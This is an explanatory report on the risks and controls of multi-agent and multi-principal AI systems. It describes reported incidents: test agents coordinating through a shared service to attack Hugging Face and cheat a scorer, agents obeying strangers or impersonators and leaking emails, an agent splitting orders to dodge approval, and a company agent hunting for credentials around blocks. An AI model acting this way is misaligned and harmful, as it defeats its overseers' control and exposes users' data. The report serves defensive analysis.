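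According to the guide, a single agent that handles many requests at once may face some of the same threats as a multi-agent system, because its separate runs may be able to change the same database or storage. The number of agents in the design is therefore a poor way to decide which analysis a system needs. It is better to list every place where one run can leave something that another will read, including temporary folders and shared calendars.

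### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

The filing agent can open confidential files but can't send anything outside the office. The mail agent can write to anyone but can't open the files. Each agent would pass a test for leaks on its own, since the filing agent has no way to get data out and the mail agent has no confidential data. Together, they can still leak last year's invoices:

1. The owner lets the two agents exchange messages, so that the mail agent can ask whether a bill has been paid.
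2. A supplier emails the office and asks for last year's invoice totals.
3. The mail agent treats the email as an instruction and asks the filing agent for the totals.
4. The filing agent has orders to help the mail agent, so it opens the files and replies with the totals.
5. The mail agent sends them to the supplier.

The filing agent was permitted to read files, and the mail agent was permitted to send messages to outsiders. Neither exceeded its permissions, but the message between them gave the pair a way to send file contents to outsiders.

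The pair is no more dangerous than the original assistant, which could both read files and send email. But the owner may think she removed the danger by separating the two permissions, and relax her other checks as a result. The separation was a real control, but it depended on there being no unguarded link between the two agents. She removed that support factor when she let them exchange messages.

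Yang and colleagues describe research on attacks of this kind, in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each step can look legitimate on its own, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request back to its source.

Attackers can also exploit the division of work. Anderson recounts a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking tasks and passed them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop the operation.

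Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Ten agents that can all write to one another form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a leak might require four agents. An easier method is to treat all agents that can reach one another, directly or through others, as one imaginary agent with all their permissions. If the owner wouldn't be willing to run that agent, she has to cut or guard a link. This method overstates the danger where good guards already exist, but it won't miss a route just because each agent looks safe by itself. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, which compares recent incidents during AI security tests, Raftari (2026) similarly argues that reviewers should test what an agent can reach by combining its capabilities, rather than only list its tools.

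### Approving the work of ten agents

The owner could still stop the invoices at the approval step, before the mail agent sends them, if she reads the draft. But every new agent adds requests. Suppose one agent asks for 40 approvals a day and each takes the owner 30 seconds, for a total of 20 minutes. Ten such agents would make 400 requests, which would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she can spare only the original 20 minutes, she has three seconds for each request, which is too short to read an invoice before approving it.

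Thirty seconds may not be enough when several agents are involved. To judge the reply to the supplier, the owner has to know why the mail agent asked for the totals and where the totals came from, and some of that information is in the filing agent's log.

She could review only the riskiest tenth of the requests, which would bring the work back to 20 minutes a day, but her safety would then depend on the rule that selects those requests. In an example invented by Reid and colleagues, a company requires approval for any order above $10,000, and an inventory agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

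Alerts cause a similar problem. *Lessons and Failure Modes*, an undated page by the operators of ASH, a system that runs several coding agents, warns that operators who are notified about everything stop reading the notifications. The page gives no counts, so this is anecdotal. The MAESTRO guide lists overwhelmed human reviewers as a threat to single-agent systems too, so adding agents amplifies an existing problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the broader point that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient.

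### A safeguard that did not start

The ASH operators also report that they once told a sub-agent, an agent that carries out tasks for another part of the system, to do research, and it instead edited a file that controlled live operations. As a safeguard, they later set up a sub-agent with access to their safety scanner, but it never started. Nobody else appears to have checked their account.

The scanner was supposed to connect through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools, but the connection failed at startup. In five consecutive runs, the sub-agent received its instructions but never created a file. The operators spent three hours looking for a fault in how they delivered the instructions, because they had read the logs from the bottom and the error was at the top.

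These five runs were harmless because the sub-agent did nothing. The risk arose when the operators fixed this by switching off the MCP connections so that the sub-agent could work. They relied instead on written safety rules in its prompt and a comparison of the project's files before and after each run, which they acknowledge is weaker than live scanning. Comparing files reveals an unwanted edit only after the sub-agent has made it, and would not reveal that it had sent an email.

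In one test, a sub-agent with the written rules refused to modify a protected file. The operators also tried a similar edit with Claude Code, another agent in their system. A small program that checks each action blocked that edit before it reached the disk. The program would have stopped a disobedient model too, whereas the sub-agent's refusal depended on the model following the rules.

The operators don't say whether the scanner was working for their main agent at the time, so the case does not compare the same safeguard in two agents. The five runs had the same cause, so they count as one observation. They are still a good reason to test each new sub-agent separately by having it attempt a harmless but forbidden action and seeing which safeguard responds.

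### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

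OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

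An analyst might have skipped the threats that involve messages between agents, because OpenAI meant each of these runs to be isolated. MAESTRO's caveat about shared storage would have led the analyst to the software service.

The incident also included a failure familiar from single agents, which is obeying someone without authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its task did not authorise it to harm a real system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation. The mail agent did much the same when the supplier wrote to it, but here the order came from another agent.

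METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This suggests that coordination amplified the failure, but measuring the effect would require running the same tasks with and without the message board. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, where attackers gain from acting in parallel before defenders can respond.

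OpenAI ran the test without the system prompts, classifiers and monitors it uses in its products, because it wanted to know what the models were capable of. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack also used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident therefore can't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this, or that ordinary safeguards would fail to stop them. It does show that agents can lack isolation even when their designers meant them to be isolated.

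The large numbers don't provide a useful rate either. Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 were at most 6% of the agents launched. Because they shared models, tasks and infrastructure and read one another's messages, they are closer to one case than to 700 as evidence about other systems. Anderson also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, which makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to OpenAI.

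OpenAI says that its production settings can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. Both results come from its own tests after the incident. OpenAI had also improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation, so the second result may overstate their value, as replays of known incidents tend to. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research investigator, writes in a summary of the investigation behind METR's report that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope, so the report can't settle how well they work.

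### Four kinds of control

Yang and colleagues sort defences for multi-agent systems into four types, which they call control primitives. An operator can combine them, and each misses different threats.

| Control primitive | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, policy and authority enforcement | Who is asking, for what purpose and with what permission, when an agent joins or requests an action | Requests that bypass the check or have lost their origin; access and data that spread before anyone revoked the permission |
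| Trust and interaction-structure control | Which agents can influence which others, and how reliable each has seemed | Agents that agree because they share a flaw; false information already in shared memory |
| Detection, attribution and containment | Messages, actions and patterns in the records that monitors collect | Anything outside those records; damage done before the monitor responded |
| State, provenance and information-flow governance | Data that passes through checked channels, with labels for its source and permitted use | Reworded data that has lost its label, hidden channels and unchecked side effects |

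An identity check would probably not have protected the invoices, because the filing agent received the request from the mail agent, which had permission to make it. The check would have helped only if the request had included a record that it began with a supplier.

Controlling the structure is simpler in this case because the owner can remove the link between the two agents, though she would lose the convenience of asking about unpaid bills. In larger groups, it often means changing how agents vote or how much weight each one gets. Some classical voting methods guarantee a sound result only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty agents but not three. If all seven run on the same model, one flaw could make them all faulty at once.

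A monitor that watches only the filing agent would record an ordinary question from a colleague. It would also need the supplier's email to recognise the leak. A monitor with access to everything could connect the two, but it would hold a lot of confidential material, and an attacker who took it over could do more damage.

Labels could stop the leak if the filing agent marked the totals as confidential and the mail software refused to send marked data. But the mail agent might write "we paid you about forty thousand last year", and that sentence might not be marked. Labels on official messages would have made no difference in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents communicated through a service not designed for messages.

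Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step doesn't close the other routes to the same harm. They distinguish containment from recovery. If the owner discovers the leak and disconnects the mail agent, the supplier still has the totals, and copies may remain in either agent's memory. In the literature they reviewed, researchers had tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Almost all the evaluations used a fixed set of agents, so they provide little evidence about open systems that strangers' agents can join.

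### Agents that check one another

More agents can also make a system safer. The MAESTRO guide points out that a lone agent has no peer to check its output. Reid and colleagues mention that several agents could vote on a decision or average their answers to correct individual errors. They offer no data, but a simple calculation shows when voting would help.

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and the owner accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If half of each agent's errors come from a flaw that affects all three at once, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. If they share all their errors, the rate stays at 10%, and the owner pays for two extra agents without any benefit.

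Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. The same reasoning applies to agents that review each other's work.

There is some evidence that agents restrained one another in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part, some argued against particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson wrote in his essay, published the same day, that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, so he may not have seen OpenAI's account. About 700 agents joined the attack despite the objections. An agent that disagrees with its peers is a weak safeguard if it can't pause them or reach a person.

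METR's investigation is also evidence about using agents as reviewers. One person reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would need about 583 hours, and the transcripts were far longer. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They say this help let them understand the incident dramatically faster, and that a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without it.

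The reviewing agents also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For instance, one summarised how an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

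If the owner adds an agent to check outgoing mail, she should therefore measure how much it catches. She can plant confidential figures in some of the mail agent's drafts, including a few that another agent has "approved", and count how many of those drafts the checker stops.

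## What changes when an agent serves several principals

The office with a mail agent and a filing agent has two agents but one principal. A system can also have one agent and several principals. Suppose the owner wants to sell her delivery van to the friend who runs the warehouse, and they agree that her original assistant will negotiate the price, write the contract and arrange the payment for both of them. This is a multi-principal system, meaning one that serves two or more principals whose interests or authority may differ.

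Errors and attacks can spread through a system by more routes when it has more agents. Adding a second principal also makes errors harder to define, because one principal may want an action the other wants to prevent.

### What a second principal adds

The owner tells the assistant to get the highest price, and the friend tells it to get the lowest. Neither instruction is a mistake or an attack, so a security check would flag neither. When a single owner contradicts herself, the assistant can follow her latest instruction until she clarifies what she meant. With two principals, that rule would favour whoever wrote last.

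The owner also tells the assistant in confidence that she would accept $9,000, and the friend tells it in confidence that he would pay up to $11,000. If the assistant keeps both secrets and splits the difference, the price is $10,000. If the owner learns the friend's limit, she can hold out for $11,000, so the leak could cost him $1,000. A refusal to answer can also reveal a secret. Suppose the owner asks whether the friend could pay another $500. If the assistant says no when he can't but declines to answer when he can, she will soon learn that a refusal means yes. To protect him, the assistant has to decline in both cases.

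Authority now depends on what is being decided as well as who is deciding. The friend may set his own limit but not the owner's, and neither may change the agreed price alone. They might disagree about whether he can cancel after inspecting the van, or the warehouse's accountant might write that the friend never had permission to buy one. An agent with one owner could refer such questions to her, but here she is a party to the dispute.

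Responsibility is also harder to assign. After Ash wiped its email setup at Natalie's request, Shapira and colleagues listed five candidates for blame: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the framework's developers, and the company that supplied the model. They left the question open. If the assistant pays the wrong account for the van, a second principal could also be to blame, though they may have had no say in how the assistant was set up.

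### Agents that obeyed strangers

Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had one owner, and the other people who wrote to it had no authority over it. This arrangement is simpler than the van sale, because an agent that could recognise its owner would know whose instructions to follow, but the agents still often failed.

Natalie asked Mira and Doug, two agents belonging to a researcher called Andy, to run commands, list files and transfer data. The agents did most of this without involving Andy, and refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. They ran on a different model from Ash, so the failure wasn't limited to one model.

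Another researcher, Aditya, obtained a large part of Ash's mailbox. One of his emails to the agent had gone missing because of a technical fault. He complained on Discord, rejected every fix Ash suggested, accused it of breaching privacy and told it that time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying it would be faster to search the list himself. Ash gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, with the senders' addresses and subject lines. When he asked for the contents, it also gave him the text of nine unrelated emails.

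Jarvis, an agent with a fictional owner, refused to give a stranger a Social Security number that appeared in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. It seems to have judged the request by its wording rather than by who was asking. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents by default satisfy whoever is speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

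In the impersonation case, a researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash replied that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash detected the mismatched user ID and refused again. But when the researcher opened a private channel under the new name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of people, and the impostor was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

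Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before this attempt succeeded. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so it can check the ID in every channel. With two principals, the agent could use a verified ID to identify who is writing, but it would still need a rule for what that person may decide.

An agent can also reach the right answer through a flawed check. A researcher called Gabriele emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they confirmed their view by asking the Discord account that he said was stolen. If it had been stolen, the thief would have given the same answer, and the real owner would have had no way to regain control.

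When an agent has a single owner, that owner can settle a dispute about what the agent will do. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, demanded larger and larger concessions until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash repeated this promise for over an hour. Then its owner, Chris, told Ash that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Alex had a genuine complaint, so an owner's decision isn't always fair, but in the van sale neither principal can make a final decision at all.

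The study did not include two people who both had real authority, so these cases can't show how an agent would treat them. But they do give the owner and her friend good reason not to rely on the model's judgement to keep their instructions and secrets apart.

### Five controls built for one owner

The approval step assumes that the person who approves an action also bears its consequences. If the owner alone approves the contract, she can let through a clause that makes the friend pay for repairs. Both should see the same final contract, and the assistant should act only when both have accepted it. Any later change should cancel both approvals. The assistant must not show them its reasoning about the price, which may include the other side's limit. Joint approval also gives each of them a veto, so they need a date on which the sale lapses if either has not answered.

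The owner's allowlist names the addresses the assistant may write to, on the assumption that anyone she trusts may receive anything the assistant knows. Her lawyer is on the list, so the assistant could send the lawyer the friend's limit without breaking a rule. Adding the friend's list to hers would make this worse, because the assistant could then send her limit to his lawyer. Allowing only addresses that appear on both lists might leave nobody to write to. It would be better to attach the permissions to the information, so that the contract can go to both lawyers but the friend's limit can't go to anyone else.

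Letting the owner read the whole log assumes that she has a right to everything in it. Here it would contain her friend's limit and his private questions, but if he hid these from her, she couldn't check the assistant's work. He also has reason to worry, because she runs the assistant and could edit the log before he sees it. They could each read their own conversations and the offers they exchange, while an auditor they both accept keeps a complete copy. The log must also record whose request led to each action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that without such a record an organisation can identify the agent at fault but not the person who authorised it.

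Shared memory is safe only if whatever the assistant learns in one task is safe to use in the next. If it notes the friend's limit, it might use that when the owner next sells him something. Either of them could also plant a false note, such as "the buyer always pays for delivery", to use against the other later. Telling the model to keep secrets isn't enough. Reid and colleagues explain that most language models learn to deal with a single user and can't reliably track who may know what. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

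Separate memories would help, but something still has to compare the two limits. Reid and colleagues suggest that the model handle only placeholders while a trusted program controls the real values. In the van sale, such a program could compare the limits and give the model only a price. But if the owner knows that the program splits the difference, she can work out from her own $9,000 limit and the $10,000 price that the friend would have paid $11,000. She and the friend would also both have a reason to misstate their limits. If the program instead proposed the van's market value and asked each of them privately to accept or refuse, a sale would show only that both found the price acceptable.

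An off switch is designed on the assumption that the owner may stop the agent whenever she likes. In the van sale, she could use it to back out if a better offer arrived after the friend had paid but before she signed over the van. If both of them had to agree to a stop, the assistant might carry on through an emergency while one of them slept. Either of them should therefore be able to pause it at once, and a neutral person should decide what happens to the unfinished steps. An escrow service could hold the friend's money until the van's papers changed hands. Otherwise he might not get it back, because neither side can reverse a transfer alone once the other has received it.

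Several of these replacements depend on an outsider both principals trust, such as the auditor or the escrow service. The office never needed one because its owner could settle everything herself.

### One agent for a whole company

OpenClaw's developers describe it as a personal assistant, but daily.dev, which runs a news service for software developers, built its own version for all its staff. Shamun describes this agent, called Smith, in *We built an org-wide AI agent in 4 days*. Employees reach Smith through Slack, and its tasks include querying the company's databases, moderating content and writing sales reports. Two people used a coding agent to write most of the first version, had it in use within four days, and spent the next three weeks repairing what broke.

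Smith had no earlier single-owner version, so Shamun's account can't show how much of the trouble came from having many users. But some faults required more than one user. Shamun calls leaking access the hardest problem in building Smith, and it included credentials from one person's session appearing in another's.

The worst problems involved GitHub, where the company stores code. Smith had a shared read-only key, a second key that could write only to its own memory, and personal access for employees who linked their accounts. Making this arrangement work took ten consecutive fixes. Smith ran commands to check whether it had access, and because all users shared one running program, a check for one employee could corrupt the next employee's session. Keys also carried over from one user to the next. Some employees received only the shared read-only access when they should have had more, and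 sometimes a previous user's write key was still in place.

The developers responded by supplying credentials again for each turn of a conversation, adding a tool that shows Smith which access it has, and blocking the commands that had caused trouble. Smith then tried other routes, such as searching the program's settings for keys, attempting a test upload and writing short scripts. The developers blocked each of these too, but Shamun admits that the list "will never be complete". While Smith was helping to draft the article, a workaround for one of these blocks accidentally ran some of the example commands in the text and copied real settings into the file, which the team noticed at once.

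Some conflicts between users were about Smith's availability rather than access. A data analyst's long, complicated requests crashed Smith about once a week. One of the analyst's conversations, with more than 170 messages, froze the whole machine, so nobody else could use Smith. Memory limits have since cut the recovery time from minutes to seconds, but the team hasn't found the cause of the crashes.

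Smith's memory poses a less obvious risk. It includes about 25 sets of instructions that Smith wrote during conversations with employees, and Shamun says nobody checks them systematically. If Smith learned something wrong from one employee, it could repeat the mistake in everyone's work. Shamun hopes that using the instructions will correct such errors, but offers no evidence that it does.

Shamun doesn't count the leaks, but his account shows that giving each employee the right permissions was not enough. The software also had to keep those permissions separate while it ran.

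### Three tiers of governance

All of Smith's users work for the same company, which can decide who may see what. Reid and colleagues sort systems of interacting agents into three tiers by how much of this common authority exists, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Main risks | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Errors that spread, private information that reaches the wrong user, requests that nobody authorised, overloaded reviewers | The organisation's own: separate contexts for each user, fixed message formats, permission checks at every sensitive action, shutdowns that reach sub-agents |
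| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules, or a platform sets them | Conflicting incentives, terms that mean different things to each side, agents that the other side can't inspect, actions that neither side can reverse alone | Each organisation's own, plus shared terms, identity systems, monitoring, dispute resolution and agreed liability |
| Open environments | No central authority | Unknown parties that nobody vouches for, harmful collective behaviour in large groups of agents | Containing and verifying every interaction, voluntary standards, public infrastructure |

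Each tier adds to the risks of the one before, and each organisation controls less of the system. In the first tier, an organisation can trust an agent because it knows where the agent came from. In the second, it relies on the shared rules or on the platform. In the third, it must verify everything itself or assume the other side is untrustworthy.

The number of principals does not determine the tier. Smith has many users but belongs in the first tier because one company governs it. Reid and colleagues allow a single team to count as an organisation, so a company whose departments set their own rules may need some of the federated controls internally. The van sale falls outside their classification because it involves only one agent. If the owner and the friend each sent an agent and signed a contract on how the two should deal with each other, they would be in the second tier. If the owner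 advertised the van publicly and a stranger's agent replied, she would probably be in the third.

Walmart's supplier negotiations come close to a real case of the buyer and seller in the second tier. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still negotiate through people. If a supplier also used an agent, the two agents would have to understand each other's terms. One might use "deadline" for the day the goods leave and the other for the day they arrive, so both could fill in the same form correctly and still disagree about whether a delivery was late.

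The tiers are a way to organise risks, and Reid and colleagues don't test whether matching controls to a tier reduces failures. They based their picture of current practice on conversations in mid-2026 with selected companies, which rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Their account of the upper tiers therefore relies more on research and expected developments than on experience. It still helps identify which controls an organisation can't provide alone.

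### When a customer sends an agent

Reid and colleagues warn that a business can easily put its own system in the wrong tier. A company with a customer-service agent may assume singular governance because it thinks its agent is the only one involved. But if a customer uses an AI browser or an OpenClaw agent to make the enquiry, there are two agents, and the company governs only one of them.

The new tier depends on the customer. Customers who have accepted the company's terms and can be trusted to follow them belong in the second tier, along with their agents. If the company can't identify a customer or trust them to follow the terms, the system belongs in the third.

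A control's record with human customers may be weak evidence of how it will perform after this change, because its designers assumed that customers would get tired and stop trying. Suppose that the warehouse's agent wrongly grants a refund in 1% of attempts to talk it into one, and that the attempts are independent. A person who gives up after five attempts has a 4.9% chance of success, while an agent that tries 500 wordings overnight has a 99.3% chance.

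The warning is hard to reconcile with another statement by Reid and colleagues, that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there. The warehouse changed nothing and might not notice that its customer had sent an agent. It had made its choice earlier, when it opened the service to the public. A company whose public agent can pay refunds or reveal account details should therefore plan for the third tier from the start, unless it can reliably identify or exclude other agents.

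Some daily.dev employees also let Claude Code, running on their own computers, ask Smith questions through a special connection. This adds an agent without changing the tier, because the company can set the rules for both agents.

### Roles and access rights

A manager might reply that none of this is new. Hospitals and banks have long let thousands of people with different duties use the same system. They give each person a role with set access rights, require a second person to approve important actions, and record who did what.

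Reid and colleagues agree that organisations can extend many of these practices to agents, and that mature standards exist for linking an agent's actions to a responsible person. Access rights also cannot be overridden by persuasion. If Ash's mail software had checked Aditya's read permissions instead of Ash's, Aditya would not have received the 124 records, however urgent he made his request sound. At daily.dev, supplying each person's credentials separately for every turn is an ordinary access control, adapted to a program that many people share.

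Even within one company, roles cover only part of the problem. They can stop an agent from opening a salary file for the wrong employee, but not from repeating a salary that it properly looked up for the personnel manager and then saved in a shared memory. The threat of dismissal also deters employees from abusing their roles, and it has no equivalent for an agent. Agents act so fast that a mistaken permission can lead to a great deal of damage before anyone withdraws it, and the withdrawal has to interrupt work already under way.

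Somebody has to assign the roles between organisations. The owner could give her friend the role of "buyer" in her assistant's settings, but he would have no reason to accept this as protection, because she could also change what a buyer may do. An online marketplace could solve the problem if both of them accepted its terms, by verifying who they are, defining what buyers and sellers may do, holding the money and settling disputes. A contract could serve some of these functions if both sides accepted a court or an arbitrator. The marketplace, court or arbitrator would be a shared authority, but a court would take far longer to reverse a bad sale than an agent would take to make one.

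A stranger's agent may not hold the role it claims. Introducing itself as the purchasing officer of a large company proves about as little as changing a display name to "Chris", as the researcher did. A digital signature could show that the same sender wrote all the messages, but not that the company gave the sender permission to buy a van. The owner could still go to court, but that is of little use if she can't find out who is behind the agent.

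She can still limit what her own assistant does with strangers. For example, it could answer questions about the van and pass on offers, while she agrees the price herself and hands over the papers once the money has arrived.

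## How to check a claim before relying on it in another system

Suppose the owner of the office assistant ends a report on four months of use with the sentence "owner approval of outgoing email prevented leaks". She read 2,400 drafts in that time, rejected six because they contained confidential material, and knows of no leak. A six-person accounts team at another company reads her report before putting an agent on its shared mailbox, where any member can give the agent work or approve its emails. The team wants to know whether the same approval step will protect its clients' invoices.

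The team can check this in six steps. It works out what the sentence claims, looks at the records behind it, and compares the conditions in the two offices. It then attacks a copy of its agent with approval on and off, introduces the real agent in stages, and publishes the results, including the bad ones. The early steps take a few hours and may show that the later ones are unnecessary.

### Four claims in one sentence

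| Kind of claim | What the owner's sentence could mean | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Approval stopped at least one leak | One rejected draft, kept with the confidential text in it |
| Frequency | Less than a stated share of emails leaked anything | A count of leaks, a count of emails, and some way of finding leaks that nobody noticed |
| Effect | There were fewer leaks than there would have been without approval | A comparison with approval on and off |
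| Transfer | Approval would prevent leaks in the team's office too | Evidence of the effect, and a check that the same support factors exist there |

If the owner kept the six rejected drafts, they establish the existence claim. No leaks in 2,400 emails would put the leak rate below about one in 800 with 95% confidence, but only if the emails were independent and she would have heard about every leak. She might not have, because a supplier who receives the wrong invoices may never mention it.

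The rejected drafts are also some evidence that the approval step had an effect, because those emails would probably have gone out if nobody had stopped them. But the owner may have let the assistant open confidential files only because she knew she would read its drafts, and she might have restricted access more without that step. She would therefore learn more from a withdrawal or ablation design. Her log also provides no evidence about whether the effect would transfer to another system.

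The team can now replace her sentence with one that her records support: out of 2,400 drafts in one office, one reader stopped six that she considered confidential, and she learned of no leak.

### Denominators and record-keepers

The right denominator for judging how well approval works is the number of drafts that contained something confidential, which is the six the owner caught plus any she missed. Using all 2,400 emails would be misleading because most of those drafts contained nothing confidential, so she could have approved them blindly without harm. Even if she missed none, catching six out of six is compatible with a reader who catches only 61% of such drafts.

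In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) writes this distinction as e = ab, where a is the chance that an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope, b is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and e is the chance of both. In one experiment Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A report that gave only the three successes would make the agent look fairly safe, although it tried almost every time. If someone copied that agent into a system with weaker barriers, more of its attempts would succeed.

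Bouke audited 22 incidents in which agents acted or tried to act outside their scope, and found that such details are often missing. In nine of the 22, the reports don't establish whether the agent could have completed its task while staying within its scope. Only one incident happened in deployment; twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services.

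That fact matters because impossible tasks seem to make the behaviour more likely. From figures that OpenAI published on the Hugging Face incident, Bouke calculates that agents were 47 times as likely to discuss a task on their improvised message board if no model had ever solved it. If all the tasks in an incident were impossible, the incident is weak evidence about how agents behave on ordinary work. The count of nine is also uncertain, because a second coder who had not seen the first coder's answers agreed with them on this question in only 55% of incidents. Most of the disagreements arose because one coder inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

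The accounts team should ask the owner whether her assistant ever faced a task that the approval step made impossible. It may not have, but the team's agent might have to send a client a statement by five o'clock on a day when nobody is there to approve it.

The team should also ask who kept the record and who gains from it. The owner designed and operated the approval step and decided which drafts counted as confidential. Her mail provider's log would be a useful second record because neither she nor the assistant writes it.

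### Grading the evidence

Bouke grades the source behind each answer in the audit. High means the auditor read the primary report, Medium means the auditor read only part of it or relied on another source that quoted it, and Low means only press or blog coverage was available. Eighteen of the 22 incidents have a High grade, and the single deployment incident has a Medium. The grades measure only how close the auditor got to the source, so a company's account of its own incident can earn a High even if it is wrong.

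*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review, groups its evidence by source: 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners, 29 benchmark records, and 17 cases from Jarmak's own systems. A ledger links claims to their support, and the catalogue lists 193 practices separately from 13 research leads. Jarmak labels the suggested starting values for a new system as personal defaults, not as effects measured elsewhere. Jarmak also assumes a large company codebase throughout and treats transfer to a single small repository as an assumption to test.

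The accounts team needs both kinds of grade because, even if the owner shows them her logs and they have seen the primary source, the logs still come from one person's own system and contain no comparison.

### Other reports of the same failure

The team can also look for cases in which approval failed. The largest collection so far is in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a taxonomy of 12 failure modes based on 695 incidents from two public repositories. The researchers started with 3,754 records, retrieved 979 that might involve agents, removed 29 duplicates, and excluded 255 after checking the linked reports. An incident can have several modes, so the mode counts add up to more than 695.

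| Stage | Failure modes (number of incidents) |
|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role of the agent (88), unclear source of information (224), limited visibility (38), insufficient control (81), boundary violation (261) |
| When something goes wrong | Undetected failure (152), no time to intervene (60), failed intervention or handoff (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over time | Drift in behaviour (56), authority that outgrows its purpose (44), unhealthy dependency (54) |

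The taxonomy is a good checklist. For example, it would prompt the team to ask whether a member who spots a bad email has time to stop it. But Wang and colleagues caution that they counted publicly reported incidents, so the counts don't measure how often each failure happens. They also define "agent" broadly. Their examples include an Alexa speaker that played music at 2 am and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 incidents, a person took part in each of the system's contributions.

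All 12 modes appeared with both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's setup shapes its failures, and that the same model can fail differently in another configuration. This is plausible, but they compared different incidents involving different systems, so they didn't observe one model in two configurations.

Their search also missed cases. In a random sample of 280 records the search had not retrieved, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 more remain among all the unretrieved records, and the 695 are perhaps three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two repositories.

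Duplicates are hard to remove. In a small sample of incidents with "agent" in the title, six of 30 appeared in both repositories, whereas the full search found only 29 duplicates among 979 records. Both repositories may cover agent incidents unusually well, or the search may have missed some duplicates with different titles. Studies can also overlap. The deployment incident in Bouke's audit, in which an agent deleted a production database in July 2025, seems to be the Replit case that Wang and colleagues also describe, so adding the two collections together would count it twice.

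### What pooling can and cannot repair

Pooling reports from several deployments shows how a control works under more conditions than one office can provide. Ten offices with an approval step will include some careless reviewers and some busy weeks, and the differences among their results show how much one office's result might mislead another. Pooling also reveals kinds of failure that a single owner never saw.

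Combining reports cannot correct errors that the reports share. If 50 offices each discover half of their leaks, the combined estimate will be very precise but only about half the true rate.

Selective reporting is a shared error of this kind. Suppose 40 offices adopt an approval step that does nothing, and by chance leaks fall in 20 of them and rise in the other 20. If only the offices where leaks fell write reports, the accounts team will find 20 reports, all favorable. Reading more of them would only make the team more confident in a useless control. The team would do better to find a group of offices that promised, before they knew their results, to publish them.

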